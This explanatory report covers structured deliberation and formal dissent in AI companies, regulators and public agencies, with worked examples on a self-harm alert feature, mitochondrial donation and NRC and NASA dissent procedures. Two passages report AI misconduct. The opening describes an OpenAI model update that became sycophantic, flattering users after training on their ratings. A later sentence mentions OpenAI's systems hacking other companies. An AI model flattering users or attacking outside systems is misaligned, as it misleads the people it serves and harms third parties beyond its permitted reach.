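According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

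One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. So users' approval helped shape the model and then counted as evidence for releasing it.

OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions but released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. It changed its process so that problems such as deception or unreliability can block a launch even if the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some launches and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

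A structured session might have helped here. A facilitator could have asked the testers for three replies that felt wrong, and then who might suffer from replies like these. Their answers could have turned their unease into a claim that OpenAI could check within days. But the need for such a session is much easier to see afterwards. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, and testers may well have had vague doubts about some that turned out fine.

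### When disagreement comes out by resignation

In autumn 2026 some disagreements became public because people quit. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in July, resigned in September and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly", as TechSpot reported. Colleagues who stayed shared some of his worries. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes one who believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

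These departures don't show that the companies had no way to discuss disagreement, because someone can get a full hearing, lose the argument and leave. But people who resign tend to leave out what a decision-maker could use. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. A company can ask its dissenters what should be done while they still work there.

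### An alert about self-harm

Suppose a company has a chat assistant with one million users. It is considering a feature that would alert a user's chosen contact if the user seemed at risk of self-harm. Everyone would have to name a contact when signing up. The company can launch the feature, launch it with conditions, or keep the current assistant, which only suggests a helpline.

Eight people meet for three hours with a facilitator. They are a product manager, two engineers, a clinical adviser, a lawyer, someone who handles complaints, a crisis line worker from outside the company, and a person who has lived through a suicidal crisis. The executive who will make the decision does not attend, but has promised to respond in writing to the group's record.

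Everyone gets a one-page brief in advance. It assumes that 0.1% of users are at risk in a given month, that the system detects 80% of them, and that it raises a false alarm for 1% of the others.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| No alert | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system correctly classifies 99% of the people who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that only about 7% of the alerts are correct.

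| Minutes | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | The facilitator explains the aim and says which options are still open |
| 10 | Everyone privately writes down a choice and what would change it |
| 40 | The group acts out two alerts and discusses them |
| 10 | Break |
| 25 | Everyone answers five written prompts and reads out the answers |
| 40 | The group sorts its disagreements |
| 35 | The group drafts conditions, a minority statement and triggers for reopening the decision |
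| 10 | Everyone privately writes down a choice again |

If all eight people make the same private choice at the start, the facilitator can assign two of them to argue against it.

In the role-play, one person plays a user, another plays the brother she named as her contact, and the crisis-line worker plays a colleague who answers the brother's call. Anyone may refuse a part, and nobody asks the participant who has lived through a crisis to play the user. The user draws one of two cards, which the others can't see, to learn whether she is in danger or was only writing song lyrics. In the scene, it is two in the morning, and the brother learns only that his sister may be at risk. The players continue for about ten minutes, then play the scene again with the other card.

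Suppose that in the song-lyrics version the sister is asleep and doesn't answer her phone. Her brother asks whether he should call the police, and the support worker can't advise him because the alert contains no details. In the other version, the alert is correct according to the brief, but the sister is furious because her brother is the person she least wanted to find out. She had named him only because the form required a name. Afterwards, the crisis-line worker can say whether real calls go like this.

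Some engineers may find the exercise silly. In Google's workshops, one person playing along was usually enough to get the others to join in.

The group then answers the five prompts of the dilemma method. These are the answers from the clinical adviser, Leila, and one of the engineers, Martin.

| Prompt | Leila | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| I think it is right to... | Launch | Leave things as they are |
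| Because of... | People in danger whom nobody else will check on | Users' control over who learns about their worst moments |
| Despite... | Thousands of frightened families | Some people who might have got help in time |
| How can I limit the damage? | Have a trained person check every alert | Give users a button to message their contact themselves |
| What do I need? | Enough reviewers at night | Evidence that users would still confide in the assistant |

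### What the figures settle

The product manager had assumed that most alerts would be right. If the brief's assumptions hold, most would be wrong, which settles that dispute. Better detection would barely help, because even if the system found all 1,000 people at risk, only 9% of its alerts would be right. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%.

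The figures also clarify another dispute, because they imply about 12.5 false alerts for each correct one. Leaving other considerations aside, launching would be worthwhile only if the average correct alert did more than 12.5 times as much good as the average false alert did harm. Leila thinks it clearly would, since a correct alert might save a life. Martin replies that most correct alerts won't save a life, and that a false one can reveal to a controlling partner what someone has been writing about.

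They disagree partly about how often an alert would prevent harm, which is a question of fact. They may also disagree about how much privacy to give up for a chance of rescue. If each of them chose again, assuming the other was right about how often an alert would prevent harm, their choices would show whether evidence about the alerts could change Martin's mind.

Leila's condition would also lower the proportion of false alerts. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 720 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 42% are correct, with 1.4 false alerts for each correct one. Someone who would accept at most five false alerts for each correct one would oppose the original proposal but support this version. But at ten minutes per alert, review would take about 1,800 hours a month, or roughly 11 full-time staff. The reviewers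 would also miss another 80 people at risk, and strangers would read private conversations, which Martin may dislike more than the false alarms.

Making the feature voluntary could also help. If 100,000 users enrol, including all 1,000 who are at risk, the system sends 800 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so 45% of alerts are correct before anyone reviews them. If people at risk are no more likely to enrol than others, that share stays at 7%. The company doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, but a small trial would give it a good idea.

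After this discussion, the group's list might look like this:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Would most alerts be correct? | Factual | Nothing more; on these assumptions, no |
| Would an alert help someone at risk? | Factual | Ask crisis services, then run a trial |
| Would users stop confiding in the assistant? | Factual | Follow enrolled users in the trial |
| How many false alerts is a correct one worth? | Value | The executive chooses and gives reasons |
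| May the company alert someone if the user objects at that moment? | Value | Decide this as a condition before weighing costs |
| Whose budget pays for reviewers? | Interests | Negotiate before the launch |

### The decision record

Suppose six of the eight now prefer to launch with conditions. They write these into the record and name a person responsible for each:

- Only adults who choose to enrol can use the feature, and the contact has to agree.
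- The assistant tells the user before anyone alerts the contact.
- A trained reviewer checks every alert, and the message to the contact quotes nothing from the conversation.
- For the first three months, no more than 20,000 people can enrol.

Martin still disagrees and writes a minority statement. It might read: "I would not launch. People in danger may stop confiding in the assistant, and we would never find out who they were. I would accept a button that lets users contact someone themselves. I would change my mind if enrolled users talked as openly as before." The statement is short enough for the executive to read and specific enough to answer. Martin, not the notetaker, should write it.

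The group also agrees on what would reopen the decision. Each trigger has to be something the company can observe. A trigger such as "detection falls below 80%" wouldn't work, because the company can't count the people at risk whom the system misses. The company could instead track the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss. On the assumptions above, they would dismiss about 84% if the people who enrolled were typical users, but only about 54% if enrolment attracted everyone at risk. The group could reopen the decision if reviewers dismissed more than 70%. Even with typical users, 20,000 people would produce over 200 alerts a month, enough to tell these two cases apart. Another trigger could be a single confirmed case in which a contact used an alert to threaten or control someone.

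The rest of the record can briefly state the options, the figures and their sources, both sets of private choices without names, and the date of the next review. The executive adds a decision and a reply to Martin's statement. If the executive launches without one of the conditions, they have to explain why in the reply.

OpenAI launched a real feature of this kind in May 2026, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a design much like the group's. Adults can nominate a contact, who has a week to accept. If the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained reviewers then check the case, aiming to take less than an hour. Any alert sent to the contact gives only the general reason for concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

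Clinicians and mental health organisations advised OpenAI, so a company can arrive at these safeguards without the session described here. But the announcement contains no error rates and no objections to the feature. An outsider can't tell from it how many false alerts OpenAI expected or thought acceptable.

### Timing, cost and competition

The best time for a session is after the first test results but before the company announces a launch date. Google's facilitators found that teams close to a major launch tended to see ethical questions as a luxury and might postpone the workshop when it mattered most. At OpenAI, a good time would be the review before a model moves from internal use to public release, since staff have tried the model by then and the company can still change its plans.

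The session takes little staff time. Eight people meeting for three hours use 24 hours between them, and a facilitator might need two more days to prepare and write up. Google's workshops take about 64 hours of participants' time for eight people over one day, and 256 for 16 people over two days. If a session leads the company to delay a launch, the delay will usually cost far more than the session did.

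Competition makes that delay harder to accept. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

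A session can't remove competitive pressure, but it can show how much of the case for release depends on it. The facilitator can ask members to choose privately twice, first assuming that no rival has the product and then assuming that a rival will launch it next month. If half the group switches to "launch" the second time, the executive should know that these members are worried about the product but more worried about losing customers. Lange and colleagues likewise concede that a workshop cannot resolve conflicts between commercial goals and social values.

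### Confidentiality and lawyers

The company can discuss the alert feature with outsiders without revealing anything about an unreleased model. Participants' private information may need more protection than the company's. Someone who hears a role-played crisis may talk about a suicide in their family, and the company should not keep a record of this. The notetaker can record the argument ("a contact may make things worse") and leave out whose experience it came from.

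The record creates a legal risk. In August 2026, after OpenAI's systems hacked other companies, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the incidents, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. If a violent partner hurt a user after receiving an alert, Martin's warnings would be powerful evidence against the company, so its lawyers may prefer that he not write them down.

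Inviting a lawyer to the session doesn't solve this. Legal privilege generally protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but a lawyer's presence alone doesn't protect a business discussion. Martin's objection could still come out even if nobody kept a record, since a court can ask the people who were there what he said. A company that expects a lawsuit also can't safely delete what it has written.

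The company should probably write the record as if an opponent in a lawsuit will read it. Legal advice goes in a separate document. The record should contain only facts, reasons and replies, without jokes or guesses about colleagues' motives. A warning that the company tested and answered looks much better in court than one it ignored, though the company may still lose a case because of it. Participants should hear these rules before they start, because someone who learns afterwards that a court may read their words is unlikely to be candid again.

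### When to skip the session

A company shouldn't hold a session if the decision is already final, because participants will notice and take the next one less seriously. There is also no reason to hold one if the law leaves only one option. If people disagree only about something a two-day test could settle, the company should run the test instead. And if a product is already hurting people, the company should switch it off first. When OpenAI saw how the April 2025 update behaved, it changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began fully withdrawing the update the next day.

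Small updates are a harder case. OpenAI concluded from that episode that no launch is really small, but no company can hold a three-hour session for every minor change. A developer could instead ask everyone who has tested an update whether they would release it and what bothers them about it. It would hold a session only if the answers were split, or if several testers were uneasy about a version that had done well in the measurements.

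The second condition might have led to a session in April 2025. It might also lead to many unnecessary sessions, because testers will often have a vague dislike of something new. A company with notes from earlier launches can estimate how often this would happen by counting how many launches would have required a session under the rule and how many of those later caused problems.

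## How could boards, inspectors and regulators use these methods, and what becomes of dissent?

When a company wants to release a contested product, its board or an ethics committee questions the proposal, an inspector applies existing rules to the case, and a regulator writes the rules or decides whether to approve the product. Inspectors can use ethical case discussion much as hospital staff do. Regulators have to be more careful, because a rehearsal with one company can be unfair to its competitors. All three also need a way to deal with people who still disagree after the decision, and existing procedures do this only moderately well.

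### Matching the method to the task

Directors usually see a proposal after managers have agreed on it and written a recommendation. A premortem or an assigned opponent suits them because both methods start from a finished plan. Directors also know less than the managers, so they should ask for any minority statement and question its writer without the managers in the room.

Moral case deliberation suits an inspector, who has a real case and limited discretion. A regulator drafting rules has to consider many people it will never meet. It can combine a survey with public workshops, or use multicriteria mapping to find out which risks different groups want the rules to cover.

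These exercises are harder to use when a regulator is deciding whether to approve a single product. Suppose two companies apply to sell similar diagnostic systems, and the regulator spends a day role-playing an accident with the first. Only the first company learns which questions worry the regulator. Officials who helped to improve its safeguards may also find it hard to reject those safeguards a month later.

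A regulator can avoid most of this by rehearsing with an invented company, as the exercises for European officials did, and publishing the scenario and the lessons for every applicant. It can also keep officials who will decide an application out of any session with the applicant.

### Inspectors discuss their own cases

A pilot by Seekles and colleagues at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate suggests that inspectors need ethical discussion no less than most people, even though somebody else wrote the rules they apply. Ten employees joined a group that used the dilemma method in eight 90-minute sessions between December 2012 and July 2013, and nine completed the series. Before each session, participants sent in cases from their own work, and the group chose one to discuss.

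They sent in 69 cases altogether. Some cases belong to more than one theme, so the numbers below add up to more than 69.

| Theme | Cases | A question from one of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with outsiders | 30 | Should I investigate because the ministry asks me to, without evidence of wrongdoing? |
| Working with colleagues | 23 | Should I challenge colleagues who want to pursue a complaint after new facts have undermined it? |
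| Strictness or leniency | 13 | Does the inexperienced manager of a chaotic organisation deserve a milder judgement? |
| Judging the care itself | 6 | May I criticise care that is legal but doesn't seem to put clients first? |
| Conflicts between other parties | 6 | May I use what a suspended director told me in private? |
| Limits of the job | 6 | May I give a patients' association critical information about badly handled referrals? |
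| A new, stricter policy | 6 | Must we publish the name of someone we are still investigating? |
| Sharing information | 5 | Should I warn an employer about an applicant who lost a job over alleged sexual intimidation? |

The law partly settles some of these questions, such as what an inspector may disclose about a job applicant, but leaves others open. Even if the chaotic organisation clearly fell short of the standards, the inspector would still have to decide how much the manager's inexperience should count. If one inspector is lenient, the next manager in the same position can reasonably expect leniency too. Seekles and colleagues cite an earlier study that found large differences between inspectors' judgements, and suggest that deliberation could help explain such differences.

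A third of the cases concerned colleagues and managers, and many of these were about whether to voice a disagreement. One participant wanted to know whether to make an issue of a principle or keep quiet. The cases reflect what nine people found difficult while the inspectorate was introducing a stricter policy, so the numbers don't measure how common each problem is.

Participants gave the sessions an average of 8.01 out of 10, but they had volunteered, and two of the paper's authors took turns facilitating. Nobody measured whether inspectors decided any case differently. Seekles and colleagues write that participants changed their behaviour, but the changes they list, such as discussing cases sooner, are ones participants said they intended to make. By the end, all nine thought it important to see a difficult situation from different perspectives, but only three had experienced this to a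 considerable degree in their daily work.

The pilot also found that staff did not always recognise moral issues as such. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with six senior people, one of whom said that staff found these situations difficult but seldom called them moral dilemmas. There is some support from the sessions, where several participants had trouble formulating a moral question even after a few meetings. An inspectorate that invites staff to report "ethical concerns" may therefore hear about few of them. It would probably learn more by asking staff which case had bothered them most that month.

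Participants also found 90 minutes too short for the ten steps and regretted that each session left most of the cases undiscussed. A few thought the method focused too much on the person who had brought the case, when the problem belonged to a team or to the whole inspectorate.

### Mitochondrial donation

Britain's consultation on mitochondrial donation shows what a regulator can learn by asking the public the same question in several ways. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. If a woman's mitochondria are faulty, doctors can move the nuclear DNA from her egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children.

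British law did not allow mitochondria replacement as a treatment. In January 2012, ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, to seek the public's views, according to the HFEA's *Mitochondria replacement consultation*. The participant numbers below come from *Evaluation of the project*, an independent evaluation by Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) paid for by the HFEA and Sciencewise, a government programme for public dialogue.

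| Method | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | About 90 people recruited in three cities, who met twice | Broad support, with conditions |
| Survey | 979 people interviewed face to face | Over half positive |
| Open meetings | 92 people who chose to come | Mostly positive |
| Patient group | Seven people affected by mitochondrial disease | Positive, and in favour of leaving the choice to families |
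| Open questionnaire | 1,836 responses from anyone who wanted to take part | More opposed than in favour |

According to Participedia, people at the workshops learned the science on the first day, then discussed the ethics and voted three times on the second. Their support for the techniques depended on better evidence of safety. They also wanted regulated clinics, counselling for parents, fair access through the National Health Service, and a ban on using the techniques for anything except having a healthy child.

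Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline*, accused the HFEA of misrepresenting its own data. Of 1,235 people who answered the questionnaire's main question, 502 found the techniques unacceptable, 349 accepted both, and 106 agreed with some caveats. The opponents were 41% of these respondents, not a majority as Cussins and Shanks call them. About 300 of another 503 letters and emails were also opposed, bringing the opposed share to roughly 46%, so opponents were the largest group in the open consultation.

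Self-selection explains the conflicting results better than the difference in format between surveys and workshops. People with strong objections had more reason to fill in a questionnaire, and some of them may have thought about embryos for years. Watermeyer and Rowe attribute the conflict partly to format, arguing that surveys tend to produce quick reactions, whereas people in a workshop can ask questions and work through their answers. Format can't be the main reason, because the face-to-face survey also gave people no time to deliberate, and most of its respondents were positive.

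Question wording also limited how people could express dissent. One survey question asked who should decide on a couple's treatment if Parliament changed the law. The options were expert regulators, medical specialists or the couple, and Watermeyer and Rowe point out that respondents had no way to say that the law should stay as it was. The open questionnaire asked a similar question and included that answer, which was the most popular, chosen by 551 of 1,143 people.

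In the second round of workshops, a video seemed to contradict what participants had heard before, and no scientist was there to explain it. Cussins and Shanks also complain that later groups did not hear about a study that had worried earlier ones. If people's support depends on which studies they hear about, it is a poor guide to what they would think later.

### How the HFEA weighed the answers

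The HFEA did not add up the responses, and Watermeyer and Rowe note that nobody intended the consultation as a referendum. A separate expert panel reviewed safety and efficacy, and the HFEA (2013) published the panel's conclusions as a standalone scientific report. This separated the factual question from the question of what people found acceptable. The HFEA's members then agreed their advice in March 2013 at a meeting the public could watch.

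The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations* quotes their conclusion that there was "general support" if the treatment was safe enough and was regulated. Progress Educational Trust reported that the HFEA's chair, Lisa Jardine, spoke of "broad support" and said the government had asked the HFEA to gauge public opinion. That is a fair summary of the survey and the workshops, but it leaves out why many people opposed the techniques.

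The safeguards in the advice reflected the conditions from the workshops. The safeguards could not satisfy people who thought that manipulating embryos in a laboratory was always wrong, or that the techniques interfered with the natural or spiritual side of reproduction.

The government did acknowledge the opponents. The ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria replacement* (2013) recognises that many respondents had significant ethical reservations, and then largely accepts the HFEA's advice. The Department of Health's *Mitochondrial donation consultation* (2014) also mentions "a body of opposition". But this second consultation was about draft regulations, and the Christian Medical Fellowship's *New government consultation on three parent embryos asks the wrong questions* objected that it no longer asked whether to introduce the techniques, only how.

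Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015. Government Science and Engineering's *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making* (2026) says there was little controversy because the dialogue had brought out people's moral concerns and the rules could address them. The article promotes the dialogue programme and has no comparison with a country that held no such dialogue. Just after the vote, Sciencewise's own Humphris-Bach (2015) called the topic "emotive and contentious" in *Public dialogue*. The dialogue plausibly helped the many people whose support was conditional, but it is much harder to believe that it made the techniques acceptable to people who rejected them on principle.

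After the second workshops, 42 of 83 participants thought the event was likely to influence government policy, although 70 of 82 thought it should.

### When a public body uses AI

Hospitals and city councils usually decide for themselves whether to use an AI system. Several instruments guide them through the questions, but some require a conversation and others only a document.

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University developed in 2021, is a script for a group discussion. Lawyers, data specialists, managers and people who know the work go through four sets of questions:

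1. Why does the organisation want an algorithm, and which public values are at stake?
2. What data and what kind of algorithm will it use?
3. How will staff use the results, and who will supervise them?
4. Which fundamental rights does the system affect, and can the organisation justify that?

For the last set of questions, the group considers how serious the infringement is, whether the system would achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit is worth the infringement. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised that last point about the city's welfare algorithm. The group writes down its answers, so the assessment produces a record as well as a discussion. In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion calling for assessments of this kind to be compulsory, but the motion did not itself make them a legal requirement.

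The Situate AI Guidebook (2024) is for an earlier stage, when an agency can still easily drop an idea. Researchers designed it with US public agencies and community groups. Its questions cover the proposed system's goals, its social and legal effects, the limits of the data, and whether the agency could manage the system. Using it is voluntary, and its main purpose is conversation. The design work identified what staff and advocates wanted to discuss, but did not test whether agencies made better decisions after using the guidebook.

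Article 27 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it mainly requires a document. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI system, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what the plan is if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authority that supervises the market. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

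The act's preamble suggests involving affected groups and independent experts where appropriate, but the article doesn't require a meeting or a record of disagreement. One official could therefore complete the assessment alone. An organisation that wants more can hold the Dutch discussion first and use the answers for the EU form. It could also attach any minority statement, so that someone who later reviews the system knows which risks people disputed.

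### Formal dissent at two American agencies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, treats disagreement differently before and after a decision. Employees who object to a document in preparation can refuse to concur and explain why, and managers have to respond before they issue it. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion:

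1. The employee normally talks to a supervisor first, then sets out in writing the position they dispute, their reasons, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change it.
2. A programme manager checks that the process covers the concern.
3. A senior manager appoints a small review panel, and the employee can suggest people for one of the seats.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates them and makes recommendations.
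5. The senior manager decides and explains the decision.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to a higher level.

The agreed summary is a sensible precaution, because without it a panel could refute something the employee never said. The employee can also ask the NRC to make the file public.

Staff file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. The best-known recent one came from Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In 2013 he argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should not run until its owner had shown that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed with him, the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running, but outsiders can now read his argument and the agency's reply.

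In 2016 seven NRC engineers bypassed the formal dissent process and petitioned the agency as private citizens over a weakness in the electrical systems of nuclear plants. Employees have also told the agency's reviewers that they feared poor appraisals or lost promotions if they dissented formally. A rule against retaliation gives limited protection, because an employee who misses a promotion can rarely prove why.

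At NASA, someone who takes part in a decision can agree with it, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. The second option is useful because it records a doubt without starting a dispute. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. If they can't agree on a text, each side writes its own. They present the case to the next manager up, and the level above that is also notified. The manager's decision goes into the programme's records, and the dissenter can appeal, if necessary as far as the head of NASA.

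Writing down the agreed facts first helps separate facts from values. The launch of the space shuttle Discovery in July 2006 shows why this matters. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both went on record against launching because foam from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle, as it had fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if Discovery was unfit to return. Their remaining objection was mainly about the risk of losing the vehicle, a risk that the head of NASA, Michael Griffin, was willing to accept.

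Discovery returned safely. That doesn't show Griffin was right, because even a launch with a serious risk of failure usually succeeds. But it was clear who had accepted the risk and why.

Disagreement at NASA has also preceded a more cautious decision. In the summer of 2024, engineers argued for weeks about whether Boeing's Starliner capsule could safely bring two astronauts home after its thrusters had malfunctioned. NASA sent the capsule back empty, although Boeing thought it could carry them safely. How much the objections contributed is hard to say, because ground tests of a thruster had meanwhile raised new doubts.

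### Does recording dissent change anything?

These cases are too few to show how often dissent changes a decision, and even a complete count would be hard to interpret. If an agency rejected 95% of formal dissents, its decisions might be sound or its managers might be stubborn. The agency might also handle disagreement well in ordinary discussion, so that only objections it had already considered became formal dissents.

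Objections probably have much more effect before a decision is published. A manager can change a draft without much embarrassment, but reversing a published decision means admitting a mistake and perhaps shutting down a plant. This is a reason to ask for written objections before the decision, as the NRC does when an employee refuses to concur. A procedure that starts after the decision is a backup for when the earlier one fails.

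Critics can fairly say that the record often protects the institution more than it helps the dissenter. After an accident, the agency can show that it followed its procedure and considered the warning. The HFEA's acknowledgement of opposition similarly made the process look balanced without changing the advice. But the same concern for reputation can help a dissenter. An official who knows that outsiders may read the reply to a dissent has to give reasons that can withstand their scrutiny, and may discover while writing that the reasons are weak.

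The reply to dissent should depend on the kind of disagreement. Peck's concern was largely factual, so the agency should tell him which earthquake studies could prove him right and when it would look at them. Opponents of mitochondrial donation objected on principle, so no study could prove them right. The government could only tell them that it understood their principle and had decided against it, and leave them to persuade members of Parliament before the vote.

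An agency can also check whether dissent is safe and useful without counting how often dissenters win. It can look for changes short of a reversal, such as an extra inspection or a new licence condition. It can ask people who have dissented whether they would do it again, and compare their promotions over the five years after they dissented with those of colleagues who had similar records and kept quiet.
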